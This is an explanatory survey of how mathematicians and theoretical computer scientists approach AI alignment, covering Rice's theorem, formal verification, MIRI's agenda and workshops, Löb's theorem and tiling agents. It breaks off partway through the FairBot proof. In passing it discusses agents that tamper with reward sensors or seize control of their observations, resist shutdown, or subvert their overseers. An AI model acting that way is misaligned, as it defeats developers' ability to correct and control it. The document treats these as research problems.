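# Mathematicians and Theoretical Computer Scientists in AI Alignment Research

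## What a theorem can say about an AI system

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Most people who work on it run experiments, in which they train a model, watch what it does and adjust the training. Since about 2012, a much smaller number of logicians, pure mathematicians, learning theorists and complexity theorists have approached the problem mathematically. They look for definitions of words like "goal" and "belief" that are exact enough to prove theorems about, and for theorems that would give a developer reason to trust or distrust a system. Some of their results are good mathematics, but people in the field disagree about how much they apply to the systems that companies sell.

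### Why passing tests leaves the question open

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is a function with many adjustable numbers, up to trillions, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error on a collection of examples. No programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows, and usually nobody can work out the rule from the weights afterwards.

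So developers run the network on examples kept out of training and count its mistakes. But as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians new to the subject, two networks can fit the same data by different internal mechanisms. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, the test cannot distinguish those mechanisms, which may behave quite differently on inputs from other sources.

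In the standard illustration, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin sat at the far right of every training level. The agent learned to move right instead. It would have scored perfectly on any number of further levels with the coin in the usual place, and the mistake showed only when the coin was somewhere else.

The coin problem is easy to fix by putting the coin in different places, but with a general-purpose system, somebody would have to anticipate every problem of this kind. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro point out that tests can reveal problems but can't prove that there are none. A proof can cover every case. If a programmer proves that a sorting routine works on every list, the proof applies even to lists nobody will ever enter.

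### What a proof is worth

A theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then so does this conclusion". If the proof is right, anyone who is sure of the assumptions can be just as sure of the conclusion. But the proof is not evidence for the assumptions, and when the subject is a physical machine, someone has to check whether the machine satisfies them.

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early mathematical work on alignment, collects several examples from cryptography of the limits of proofs. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption scheme could also efficiently factor large numbers. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard, so the scheme's "provable security" rested on a plausible but unproven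 assumption. Ron Rivest then pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it didn't cover that kind of attack. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. A digital signature scheme that came with a security proof in 2007 was broken two years later because of an error in a four-page argument.

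Formal verification deals with that last kind of failure by proving, in a form a computer can check, that a system meets a written specification. A well-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may touch). Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification, and they list the proof's assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware all work correctly. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the formal model, and the developers know that there are others. They also warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

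A system that has been proved correct can still fail if the real machine differs from the model used in the proof. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) give the example of row-hammer attacks in *BP*, a paper on the fine print of formal proofs. The usual model of a computer assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but on some real memory chips, repeatedly accessing one row of cells flips bits in an adjacent row. An attacker can use this to compromise a verified system without refuting any theorem.

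The proof still has value. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the kernel's verifiers, as saying that it took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that a reviewer could concentrate on what was left. That greatly reduces the reviewer's work, but it depends on having a specification. Engineers can write down what a kernel should do, whereas nobody has managed to write down "what the user intends" in the same way.

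### Rice's theorem

One old theorem is correct, but people usually draw the wrong conclusion from it. They often cite it as a reason to think that proofs about AI are hopeless.

A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Henry Gordon Rice proved, in work published in 1953, that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always answer, correctly and in finite time, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. "Never does the forbidden thing" is such a property, whatever the forbidden thing is.

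The proof leans on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. Now suppose that somebody did have a perfect safety checker. Take any P and x, and write this program:

```
Q:
    run P on x, hiding anything P does
    do the forbidden thing
```

Q is unsafe if P halts, because Q then reaches its second line, and safe if P runs forever. Checking whether Q is safe, without running it, would therefore determine whether P halts. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

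The same trick works for other properties. A program that runs forever and does nothing visible either has the property in question or lacks it. We choose some program B for which the opposite is true, and replace the second line of Q with "now behave exactly like B".

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied this argument to AI, and many press reports took it as showing that safe AI is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem is about *arbitrary* programs, but an engineer cares about a particular one. Similarly, no procedure settles every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

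Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, which would make the halting problem relevant again. The Cambridge reply is that engineers could build the machine so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. That seems right in principle, but it would be harder to do with today's AI agents, which routinely write and run new code. Engineers would have to restrict which code these agents may run or what that code can access.

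The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs through a mechanism called eBPF, whose verifier admits only the ones it can prove safe. Rice's theorem allows this because the verifier doesn't have to classify every program correctly, and it does reject some harmless ones. Another approach is to design the system for proof from the start. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest beginning with components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. They also describe a cruder construction, in which a judge function checks the network's outputs and each output the judge rejects is replaced with a fixed one that it accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, as long as the network and the judge always finish running, but all the difficulty then lies in writing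 the judge.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover a single trained network, because the network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. In principle, one could check it by trying every input, but Melo and colleagues point out that there are 2^L possible inputs of L bits. For 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of plain text, that is about 10^301 inputs, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If the network runs in an open-ended loop, as agents do, it is no longer guaranteed to stop unless the designers limit the number of steps.

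Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. A fixed finite system may be checkable in principle, but the check is intractable in the worst case. If the system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can determine for every such system whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The result does not rule out verifying a system that accepts only rewrites that come with a proof that the property survives. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that such a system has given up some of its generality, so part of the disagreement is about how general a system must be to count as AGI.

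### Worst case and average case

Rice's theorem is a worst-case result, because a single program that a checker misjudges is enough to defeat it. A worst-case guarantee covers every input or every model in some class, while an average-case guarantee covers a typical one drawn at random. The two can differ greatly. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved a relative of Rice's theorem for software that screens the programs an AI agent writes, and then tried about two million randomly generated programs. A short trial run exposed almost all of the unsafe ones. The programs that beat the screening software are the ones somebody designs to beat it, for instance by having the program obtain the software's verdict on itself and then do the opposite.

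The kind of guarantee alignment needs depends on the worry. If the worry is that a medical chatbot will occasionally make a mistake, an average over realistic questions is about the right thing to measure. If the worry is a hostile user, or a capable system that looks for occasions when nobody is checking, the inputs that matter don't arrive at random, so an average is not much use. Averages also depend on which inputs they cover, and the coin-collecting agent's excellent average covered only levels with the coin on the right.

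Arb Research, which publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety, labels research agendas by the case they aim at. It gives the label "average" to the everyday work of adjusting models after their initial training, which it estimates occupies more than 500 people. It gives the label "worst-case" to AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of a model on the assumption that the model is trying to subvert its overseers. Mathematicians tend to be drawn to the worst case because a proof offers something there that testing can't. But worst-case statements about large networks are often false, or true but too hard to prove. That difficulty later led one group to give up on strict proof in favour of heuristic arguments, which are reasoned estimates that are open to revision.

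### Ideal agents and trained networks

Much of the early mathematics of alignment is about an idealised agent rather than neural networks. This agent holds beliefs as probabilities, updates them by Bayes's rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a classical reason to take this model seriously. They proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, the agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Levine adds that competition may eliminate agents with circular preferences, because they will pay for a series of trades that takes them back to where they started, but poorer.

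But the idealised agent has unlimited computing power. Exact Bayesian updating means summing over every possible state of the world, and exact planning means searching an exponentially large space of futures. No real system can do either on a sizeable problem. A trained network also doesn't come with a utility function that anyone could look up. Developers choose the reward used in training, but the coin experiment shows that the agent may pursue something else.

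Theories much closer to practice have the same sort of gap. Sumio Watanabe proved precise results about how well certain models predict new data, and the results allow for the kind of redundancy among weights that real networks have. They are exact for a learner that follows Bayes's rule, but engineers train networks by gradient descent, the nudging procedure described above. Levine lists as an open problem whether gradient descent favours the same solutions.

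### Four groups and their questions

The people who brought mathematics to alignment came from different fields and mostly kept asking the questions they had learned to ask there.

Logicians study what a reasoner can prove about itself or about another reasoner. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code, and each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that both cooperate, even though the condition seems circular.

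Learning theorists ask what a learner can infer from data, how much data it needs, and what it will do on new cases. The coin problem falls within their field. Levine proposes a one-dimensional version in which the coin's position is random in a small fraction of training episodes, and asks how likely the trained network is to move right even when the coin is elsewhere. In September 2026 the survey listed this question as open even for a network two neurons wide.

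Complexity theorists and cryptographers study what one party can learn from another that is more powerful or may be lying. Sometimes they prove that there is a limit. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI verifier that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer. They construct a program that queries the verifier about itself, misbehaves if the verifier certifies it as safe, and behaves safely otherwise. Certifying the program would make the certification false, so an accurate verifier never does, and the program is therefore safe. A person who trusts the verifier's accuracy can reach this conclusion, but the verifier can't certify it.

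Category theorists and formal-methods researchers ask how to describe a complicated system in parts and prove that the assembled whole meets a specification. Dalrymple (2023) set out a programme of this kind for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, that would combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs about how an AI system acts in it. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will find the proofs. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and they say the checker could be a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and understand. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published on the LessWrong forum, objects that proving a piece of software is no threat to anything would first require a specification of all the ways its actions might harm the rest of the world, which amounts to "proving a negative in the worst possible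 way".

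## The argument from founding theories: Turing, Shannon and cryptography

Proving that an AI system does what its users intend requires first defining what that means, and nobody has managed to do so. Researchers at MIRI took this as a sign that alignment lacked a basic theory like those Alan Turing supplied for computing and Claude Shannon for communication. They thought the field needed one before engineers built anything smarter than people.

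In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. They granted that engineers have often built things first and understood them later. They wanted to know exactly what problem an AI system is supposed to solve, and why we should expect a given system to solve it. They thought mathematicians could start on the first question at once, though the second had to wait for the systems.

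### Chess on an unlimited computer

They used chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He rightly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but one of his reasons was bad. He thought no machine could play chess because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, while no move in chess does.

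Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could play perfectly, given enough time. It lists every legal move, every reply, every reply to that, and so on until each line of play ends. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, there are some 10^120 lines to examine. Shannon put the wait for the first move at over 10^90 years, at a millionth of a second per line. (That is generous. The sum comes to about 10^106.)

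In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares argued that if you can't say how you would write a program even for a computer the size of Jupiter, you are probably missing concepts as well as speed. Shannon's practical proposal for a chess machine supports this. The machine looks only a few moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a rough formula (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook), and works backwards from the scores as the perfect player would. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on this way of working, notes that it still took 47 years and several new ideas to get from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov.

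Soares then argued that nobody could do even a much easier task than alignment. The task is to use the Jupiter-sized computer to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, meaning carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. A brute-force method exists for problems that come with a score. The computer treats every possible program as a guess about how the world works, discards those that its observations contradict, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that the remaining programs predict will score highest. But this method uses only the programs' predictions and never examines how they represent the world. To count diamond, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still find them after the model had changed to describe quantum fields instead of atoms. A sensor that counts diamonds doesn't solve this, because the highest-scoring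 plan may be to tamper with the sensor.

Shannon's chess paper is a weaker precedent for alignment than it looks. The perfect player takes up a small part of the paper and rests on a theorem that Shannon credited to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of the paper is about playing tolerably well. It also mentions a machine that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built by 1914, which could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, so a partial chess machine was working decades before the general theory. The rules of chess also define checkmate, while alignment still lacks a definition of winning.

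Assuming unlimited computing power can also hide the real problem or create a false one. *Unbounded analysis* illustrates the first risk with an agent that checks a planned successor by simulating it exactly. This works only if the agent is bigger than its successor, so it cannot help an agent that wants to build something smarter. A commenter under Soares's post suspected that the assumption also creates part of the diamond puzzle, because a real system with limited resources would switch between several rough models and would never have a single "true" model in which carbon atoms could go missing.

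### Rockets and cannonballs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, turned the argument into fiction in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue on MIRI's website. In its world people have aeroplanes but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Beth, a mathematician, is trying to work out how fast a cannon must fire a ball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody plans to fire spaceships out of cannons. Beth replies that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it's alarming that she can't solve it.

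The ball stays in orbit if gravity supplies the acceleration that circular motion requires, so g = v²/R. With Earth's radius and surface gravity, v is about 7.9 kilometres per second. Beth thinks the chance of hitting the Moon by pointing a rocket at it is roughly zero. She wants results like this to raise the chance of success above zero, but isn't hoping for certainty.

The dialogue explains very well why someone might work on a problem that looks irrelevant. It is much weaker evidence that the problem is relevant, since readers side with Beth because they already know Newton was right. Beth doesn't know that, and she admits her question may not matter. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics wasn't enough to reach the Moon, and that many other problems were at least as hard.

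### What engineers got from Shannon

Shannon's 1948 theory of communication is a better example than the chess paper of what a founding theory can do. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability 0.11, a sender could transmit every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which has probability 3 × 0.11² × 0.89 + 0.11³, or about 3.4%. Five copies reduce the error to 1.1%, but the message takes five times as long to send. To get the error close to zero this way, the sender would have to repeat each bit so many times that the transmission rate would also be close to zero.

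Shannon proved that there is a much better way. The channel has a capacity C, which depends only on the flip probability p:

```
C = 1 − H(p)
H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)
```

For p = 0.11, H(p) is 0.350 + 0.150 = 0.500, so the capacity is about 0.5. If the sender transmits less than half a bit of message per bit sent, some code with long enough blocks can make errors as rare as the sender likes, but no code can do this above that rate.

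A rough count explains the limit. In a block of 1,000 bits, the noise flips about 110, and there are roughly 2^500 ways to choose which. Each codeword (a block the sender might transmit) could therefore arrive as any of about 2^500 strings. Only 2^1000 strings exist, so at most about 2^500 codewords can have sets of possible arrivals that don't overlap. Choosing among 2^500 codewords conveys 500 bits, which is therefore the approximate limit for a block. Shannon proved that, surprisingly, codewords picked at random come close to this limit.

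Random codes were impractical because the receiver would have to compare each block with an astronomical number of codewords. Engineers had no practical codes close to capacity until the 1990s. In the meantime, they knew how far their codes fell short of capacity and that they shouldn't waste time trying to beat it.

The achievable rate also depends on the kind of noise. If an adversary who knows the code chooses which 11% of the bits to flip, the best guaranteed rate is lower than 0.5. This is again the difference between average case and worst case, and a founding theory for alignment would have to state which one it covers.

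### What alignment would have to define

The closest thing to channel capacity in MIRI's agenda is a question: what number captures how well an agent would perform in the real world? Soares and Fallenstein pointed to a "preliminary answer" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had published in 2007. In simplified notation, the score of an agent π is

```
score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)
```

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ. The score is therefore a weighted total of the agent's performance across these environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

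This definition is exact, but it measures capability. The agent gets its reward through its observations, and Soares and Fallenstein warned that the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of what they observe, so a very dangerous system could score extremely well. The measure also places the agent outside its environment, whereas a real AI runs on hardware that it could alter or damage. Fixing the reward problem would require a score that depends on what happens in the world, which is the same difficulty as in the diamond example.

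The agenda's other candidate was *corrigibility*, meaning that an agent accepts correction from its developers. The shutdown problem is a small version of this. It asks for preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. Soares and Fallenstein said a formal definition of corrigibility remained "elusive" and the best partial solution to the shutdown problem was unsatisfactory.

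More basic definitions are missing too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by deep-learning theorists, lists how to define the "features" that a neural network learns as an open problem. Features are roughly the concepts that the network's internal numbers represent. It's hard to see how anyone could define a network's goals in terms of its internals without first solving something like this problem.

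### Three histories

In computability, the theory mostly came first. Turing defined a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, takes this as the model for research on agents and describes Turing as studying computation, without needing experiments, in order to build better computers.

The argument seems right about experiments but wrong about the motive. Turing's paper answered a question in logic, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement, and its "computers" were people with pencils. Much of the reason to trust his definition of computability was that Alonzo Church had arrived at a very different-looking one that turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The theory did not strictly come before the machines, though, since Charles Babbage had designed a programmable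 one a century earlier.

Steam engines came well before thermodynamics. Thomas Newcomen had one pumping water out of a mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not ask what limits an engine's efficiency until 1824. In modern form, the maximum efficiency is 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between boiling water (373 K) and a cool room (293 K) can turn at most 21% of its heat into work. This limit is as precise as Shannon's, and it followed a century of trial and error. Simon and colleagues think deep learning is developing in the same way.

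The safety record of steam power also gives little support to the theorists' argument. Boilers kept exploding for decades after Carnot's work, and inspections and construction standards did more to stop the explosions than thermodynamics did.

Cryptography is the most encouraging precedent. Aaronson, a complexity theorist who had worked on safety at OpenAI, appeals to it in the comments on *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* (2025). Public-key encryption existed in the 1970s, but "secure" meant little more than that nobody had broken it yet. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined security with a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance.

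This ruled out any public-key scheme that always encrypts a message the same way, because the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare. Later definitions let the attacker request decryptions of other messages, which covers the kind of trick Rivest had used against Rabin's scheme. Each definition covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as they fit the rules of the game.

That is very close to what alignment researchers want, since they also worry about behaviour that no test has revealed. But a cryptographer designs a scheme so that it can be proved secure, while nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network. It is also far easier to write "the attacker can't tell which message it was" as a game than "the system does what we meant".

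### Theories that founded nothing

These histories all feature theories that worked. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, and Peter Guthrie Tait went on to classify knots. Their work led to a respectable branch of mathematics but did not explain what atoms are.

An anonymous critic of Altair argued in the comments that people remember the abstract mathematics that became useful and forget the rest, which is nearly all of it. The critic also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat definition, and quoted Richard Ngo, who contrasted people looking for simple laws of planetary motion, who were going to succeed, with people looking for equations that explain why some start-ups do well. Nobody knows whether agency is more like planetary motion or start-up success, and much depends on the answer.

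Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that a few successes like Turing machines and information theory may be worth many failures. That seems a fair answer to the argument from base rates, but it doesn't address the critic's other complaint, that physicists eventually checked their thought experiments against the world. Altair had written that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant, and a researcher in that position has little chance of discovering that a definition is the wrong one.

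### Deep learning without much theory

Neural networks have become very capable even though theory, as Simon and colleagues admit, plays little part in everyday practice. They call the training of large models "more alchemy than science". Perhaps alignment could also progress without much help from theory.

Soares had an early version of this argument with Jacob Cannell in the comments on the 2015 post. Cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation and people judge techniques by trying them, and proposed testing safety on weaker systems first. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their hand-written rules, until Judea Pearl and others worked out how to reason with probabilities on graphs. Cannell, who had the stronger case on the history of AI capabilities, answered that Pearl's methods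 had replaced expert systems in only a few areas and that neural networks finally displaced them in most of the others.

Simon and colleagues expect a theory, and they point to parts already in use, such as rules for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones. But they expect it to resemble physics, with ideas drawn from experiments and predictions about average behaviour and overall statistics. Such a theory could make AI much more predictable without letting anyone predict whether a particular model will misbehave in some rare situation.

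### Cases nobody can afford to test

The best reply is that safety differs from capability. If a new training method fails, the developer loses some time and money and tries another. Aaronson recalls Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing in 2022 that for safety "we tried it and it worked" was no longer good enough. Altair goes further, arguing that sufficiently powerful agents don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to experiment on, while current models don't show the phenomenon in question. The anonymous critic answered that humans and current models are at least partly agents, so a theory of agency should explain something about them. That answer gets stronger as AI agents take on more work.

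Soares and Fallenstein's own example shows why both theory and tests are needed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One evolved circuit used tracks on the board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Neither a simulation without radio waves nor a proof based on the same simplified physics would have revealed this. The researchers found out because they had used real hardware.

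Altair cites the nuclear physicists, who got their first chain reaction mostly right at the first attempt. They had a good theory, but they had also built about thirty smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction, and measured how the neutrons multiplied in each. They used the theory to extrapolate from those safe experiments to the dangerous one. An alignment theory that allowed similar extrapolation for AI would be extremely valuable, even if it never produced a proof of safety.

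A founding theory for alignment may not arrive in time. Gillen, in the 2026 announcement *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, repeats the case for theory, which is that AI developers lack most engineers' ability to reason precisely about situations they have never seen. But Gillen also expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks efforts to delay it above most technical research. Shannon's theory of chess took more than forty years to lead to a world-champion program, and his theory of communication took more than forty to lead to a code near capacity, even though both had their definitions from the start.

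## MIRI's workshops and the mathematics of self-reference, 2012–2015

MIRI needed mathematicians to work on a founding theory of alignment, but in 2012 it had very few. It had started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and since about 2006 it had mostly organised conferences and published essays. In November 2012 it brought four researchers together for a week as an experiment, and they proved a theorem about how a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, this encouraged the institute to hold more workshops, and early in 2013 it made mathematical research its main activity.

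### Who came and who stayed

MIRI held five workshops in 2013. The first, in April, lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, though only five stayed for all of it. The group tried as many problems as it could to find out which were tractable. The other four lasted a week each and had 8 to 13 participants. Altogether 35 researchers took part. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science, but only three were assistant professors or above. Almost all were under 30.

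Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wanted more experienced people, who would know the existing results and how to write for journals. But the senior researchers he talked to often complained that MIRI's problems weren't formal enough or took too much effort to understand. The workshops also led to less independent research than he had hoped.

The workshops worked better as a way to recruit. MIRI hired Benja Fallenstein in 2014, after Fallenstein had attended four of them. Nate Soares learned enough mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks to attend a workshop in 2013, and was running the institute by 2015.

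In 2015 MIRI tried to ease what its *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes as a "talent bottleneck". It held six summer workshops and ran a three-week summer fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. According to Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016), MIRI also sponsored 36 MIRIx events, which were workshops run by local groups.

The research team grew from three people to six. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) describes the newcomers' backgrounds. Patrick LaVictoire had a doctorate in mathematics and experience in data science. Jessica Taylor had just finished a master's degree in computer science. Andrew Critch had written a doctoral thesis on algebraic geometry and machine learning, then worked as an algorithmic trader. Scott Garrabrant came from the fellows programme and was finishing a doctorate in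 combinatorics. Mihaly Barasz, a former Google engineer who had attended the earliest workshops, accepted a job but postponed it. The 2015 fellows programme eventually produced one full-time and two part-time researchers, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*.

### An agent that builds its successor

One of the main problems at these workshops was how an AI that rewrites itself, or builds a better AI to replace it, can know that its successor will be safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

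They wanted these agents to rely on proofs because small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%. It would be hard to get the risk per rewrite low enough by testing on sample problems. A proof has no such risk as long as its axioms are true and nobody has made a mistake in it.

Suppose that the parent agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) with some facts about its surroundings added. It takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a child that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The parent would like to reason as follows:

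```
1. If the child takes action b, it has a proof in T that b is safe.
2. So T proves "b is safe".
3. So b is safe.
```

The first two steps follow from the child's code. The third requires the general principle that whatever T proves is true, because the parent knows only that the child will have some proof about some action. When the parent acts on a proof in T itself, it has the actual proof and does not need this principle.

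Write □φ for "T proves φ". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any theory T that includes Peano arithmetic,

```
if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.
```

So T can prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" only when it can already prove that b is safe. If T could prove this conditional for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The parent could instead check each of the child's future actions itself, but then there would be little point in building a smarter child.

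The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. By a standard construction, there is a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "□L → φ". Then T proves each of these lines:

```
1. □L → □(□L → φ)     L is equivalent to □L → φ
2. □L → (□□L → □φ)    proofs can be combined
3. □L → □□L           T can verify that a proof is a proof
4. □L → □φ            from 2 and 3
5. □L → φ             from 4 and the assumption
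6. L                  line 5 is equivalent to L
7. □L                 lines 1 to 6 are a proof of L
8. φ                  from 5 and 7
```

If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

### Partial ways round

The simplest solution is to give the child a weaker theory. The parent can use T with extra axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, while the child uses plain T. But the grandchild then needs a still weaker theory, and after finitely many generations the theory can't be weakened any further.

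Another idea is an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each with an axiom that the next one's proofs are correct, so that no theory has such an axiom about itself. But the theories are identical except for their numbering. T₀ can show that T₁ proves everything T₀ proves, because adding 1 to every index in a T₀ proof gives a T₁ proof. Since T₀ also has the axiom that T₁'s proofs are correct, it proves that its own proofs are correct, and by Löb's theorem it is inconsistent.

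Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by having Tₙ assert that Tₙ₊₁ is sound only on the condition that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every n. Peano arithmetic can then check the condition for any particular n but can't prove it for all n at once, which blocks the renumbering trick. However, T₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes and which would be an alarming conclusion for a real AI to reach.

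Fallenstein found a different method, which adds a constant k to the theory but no information about its value. If k is positive and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with k − 1 in place of k. When the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1. The theory stays consistent however large k is, so from the outside we can choose a value big enough for as many generations as we like. But it is hard to say what k would mean to the agent.

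Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar later implemented a form of reflection in HOL, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. They showed that an infinite chain of reasoners could each trust the next, provided that they could not keep delegating the same task forever. Without that restriction, an agent that must eventually press a button could leave the job to its successor, and each successor could do the same. Every agent would then have "proved" that the button gets pressed, even though none of them would press it.

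The theorem from November 2012 took a different approach, using probabilities. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent theory of arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz asked whether a system could at least know its own probabilities. They proved that some assignment of probabilities P satisfies this condition for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

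```
if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1
```

The difficult cases are sentences such as G, which is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were 0.3, the system would be certain that P(G) is less than 1/2 and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.7, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The solution is for P(G) to be exactly 1/2. The system is then certain that P(G) is between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around 1/2, but it can remain unsure whether P(G) is less than 1/2. This result describes beliefs, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a self-modifying agent with probabilistic beliefs should make decisions.

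### FairBot

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that build successors, but it helps agents that are trying to cooperate. The best-known result from the April 2013 workshop is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players who choose independently both defect and get 0.

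In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Economists had studied this game since the 1980s, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs where neither player could gain by switching to another. Two copies of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, form such a pair. But CliqueBot defects against a program that does the same thing with slightly different code. A program could avoid this problem by simulating its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other may never finish.

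Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program they named FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

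When FairBot meets another FairBot, each is looking for a proof about the other, and it seems equally possible that both find one or that both fail. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". From the code, Peano arithmetic proves

```
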